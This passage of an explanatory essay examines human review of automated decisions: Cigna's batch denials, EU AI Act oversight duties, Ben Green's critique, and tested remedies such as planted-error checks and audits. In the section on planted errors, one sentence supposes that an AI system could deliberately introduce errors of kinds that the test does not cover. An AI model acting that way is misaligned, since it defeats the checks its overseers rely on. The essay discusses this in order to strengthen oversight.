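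People can also struggle with the cases that the software sends them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When participants saw the model's top two answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right, but no better on those it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when participants worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. A lender that sends doubtful files to its officers might therefore do better to ask them a specific question, such as whether last year's income was typical, before showing them the score.

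### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers can catch very little if they never open the file. Laws in many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, signed denials in batches. A program flagged claims that did not match PXDX, Cigna's list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. The list used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

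Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. At five minutes a file, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and the test confirmed it. Cigna wrote that the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, as Cigna itself estimated that only 5% would appeal.

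Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care, but it declined to give further details. Former Cigna doctors confirmed the quick rejections and said the numbers on the company's spreadsheet were denials. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued in California, alleging that the company had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

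Costs help explain why the reviews were so fast. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to reject over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A full review would have cost more than that, so the denials saved money only if doctors barely reviewed the claims.

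If the doctors did work as their former colleagues described, they would have caught almost none of the list's errors and added almost none of their own. The outcomes would have come from the list, although the letters told patients that a doctor had decided their claims.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores individuals' creditworthiness. It divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it.

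The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out the provider's duties. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

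Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system, stop using it if there is reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and keep any logs the deployer controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

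A reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case would hardly have the "necessary support". But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires deployers to measure that share. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of automation bias, the system's design and the context of its use. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. Awareness may achieve little anyway, since explaining such errors in advance helped students in the flight simulator only a little.

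None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the trade association Leaseurope, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs its filter in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely. The data protection rule applied in the SCHUFA case has no such exemption.

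### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Green observes that governments permit algorithms in sensitive decisions because they assume a person will catch the mistakes. Article 14 is a later example of the same approach.

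Green's next premise is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. The experiments on automation bias support this, as do those in which people overruled advice that was better than their own judgement. But even poor reviewers can be useful, since in the example of 10,000 cases they help once they catch a quarter of the errors.

Some tools also make people better reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking debt claims in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. The assistant cites evidence for each legal requirement. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The reviewers checked creditors' paperwork rather than an algorithm's decisions, so the study does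 not refute Green. But it suggests that his premise applies more to simply requiring a reviewer than to every possible way of designing the review.

Green infers from this premise that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could not defend using an unreliable algorithm alone can defend it by pointing to the person who signs off on the decisions. The Cigna case fits this description, though Cigna is a private company and Green writes about governments. The inference is hard to test because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't add a reviewer. Some agencies would have automated the decision anyway, as Australia did with Robodebt.

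The problem in the Cigna case may instead have been enforcement. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. If so, the law already required doctors to do more than sign.

Green adds that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of the agency that chose the system or the vendor that built it. People assign a human more responsibility when her teammate is an AI, and mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI. But a law can hold the reviewer, agency and vendor all responsible, and the AI Act at least gives separate duties to the system's vendor and the organisation using it.

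He concludes that governments should rely on "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could start. Democratic approval does not guarantee a good outcome, since the Dutch parliament passed the harsh rules behind the childcare scandal. The demand for evidence is easier to defend, because the agency must show that its reviewers catch errors before anyone depends on those reviewers.

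### Remedies that researchers have tested

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the success of human review depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether she can respond effectively.

A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's advice cannot simply copy it. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning, Chen and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians. Some gave their diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion, and others saw the AI's opinion first. In both cases, the system then compared the two assessments and commented on where they differed. Clinicians who judged first scored 82%, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%.

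The trial supports having software set out disagreements, but gives no reason to think that it helps for the clinician to judge first. One problem may have been that the AI's assessment was not independent of the clinician's, although Everett and colleagues had designed the two to be. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later check of 58 cases. When the AI answered second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. An organisation that wants two separate opinions therefore has to hide the person's judgement from the software, as well as the software's output from the person.

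Judging first has other drawbacks. The reviewer has to work through the whole file, so the organisation loses much of the time it hoped to save, and she may defend her first answer against correct advice. The remedy makes most sense for a small number of cases where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Suppose the small-business lender adds 100 files with known mistakes to its officers' work and they catch 30. The estimate is 30%, but with so few files the true rate could be between about 21% and 39%. If the break-even point is 24%, the lender can't tell whether its review does any good. With 400 planted files and the same catch rate, the range narrows to between 25% and 35%. The lender would also need to plant correct files to find out how often officers wrongly reverse them. It would have to remove all the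 planted files before anyone acts on them.

A good result may still be misleading. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure how well people detect only the types of error someone thought to plant. Officers who catch every forged bank statement may not notice that a model exaggerates the risk of temporary closures. The problem would be worse if an AI system introduced errors deliberately, since it could choose types outside the test. Experiments have used planted errors mainly to measure reviewers' performance, not to test whether regular planting keeps them alert.

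### Remedies with weaker evidence

Remedies that change the organisation around the reviewer have much less evidence behind them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either largely conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Controlled studies of this kind can compare interface designs, but they cannot test how different ways of running a department affect review.

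Audits of random samples can find types of error that nobody thought to plant. An auditor takes finished cases at random, including those the software never flagged, and decides each again without seeing the earlier result. If 4% of the decisions are wrong, an audit of 300 cases should find about 12. That is enough to notice a serious failure, but the lender would have to audit roughly 3,000 of its 10,000 cases to reliably distinguish 296 errors from 416. An audit of refusals can establish that an officer ignored the florist's hospital letter, but not whether the florist would have repaid the loan.

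Protected time is an obvious remedy when reviewers have only seconds per case. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". But time alone may not be enough, because checking also has to be worth the reviewer's effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, pass on the AI's output unchecked, or check it and redo the work if she finds an error.

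Using the values in their main illustration, suppose she gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. A success is worth 8 to her and a failure costs her 6. If doing the task takes effort worth 2.5, her expected gain is

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0.

If she passes on the AI's output without checking it, she expects

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.

So she delegates, even though more tasks go wrong. The organisation gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the cost of her effort, and her delegating reduces its net gain from 6.75 to 4.9. If she is poor at spotting errors, checking isn't worth her while. A colleague who is much better at spotting them would choose to check, find about 58% of the AI's errors and get 80% of tasks right, which would raise the organisation's net gain to about 8.5.

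These numbers are illustrative, but the model suggests that extra time would help the second worker, who would use it to check more. The first might use it to process more cases. Making errors easier to find may help her more than extra time would. The default-judgment assistant improved accuracy and reduced the time people needed. Huang and colleagues also warn that changing workers' incentives can backfire.

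The power to stop a system matters when the same error affects every case, since a reviewer who can only reverse individual decisions must correct it each time. The evidence comes from case studies rather than trials. Australian tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging while Robodebt continued, whereas the Dutch police phased out their crime-prediction system after an evaluation. An organisation could decide in advance what would trigger a stop, such as an audit that finds errors in more than 6% of cases. It would also need enough trained staff to take over, or managers would be reluctant to stop the system.

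A named owner is responsible for the whole system, including its error rate and its reviewers' workload. The experiments on accountability had mixed results and tested people who operated a system rather than managed one, so they give only indirect support for naming an owner. A head of lending who can change the cutoff or suspend the filter could act on what the audits find.

Green proposes approving the whole system before use, and at least one example is encouraging. The municipality that assessed its recruitment tool before connecting it found that recruiters could not tell which scores came from people, and made the vendor disclose this. The example is evidence that a prior assessment can find a fault, but not that it leads to better decisions.

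Such an assessment could include a trial of the reviewers. The lender could take several hundred old files for which it is confident of the right answer and have the software and the officers decide them both separately and together, with the officers working at their normal pace. If the officers and the software together made more mistakes than the software alone, the lender would have to redesign the review or justify it on other grounds, such as giving applicants a person to talk to. It would also need to repeat the trial whenever the vendor changed the model, because a new model makes different errors.
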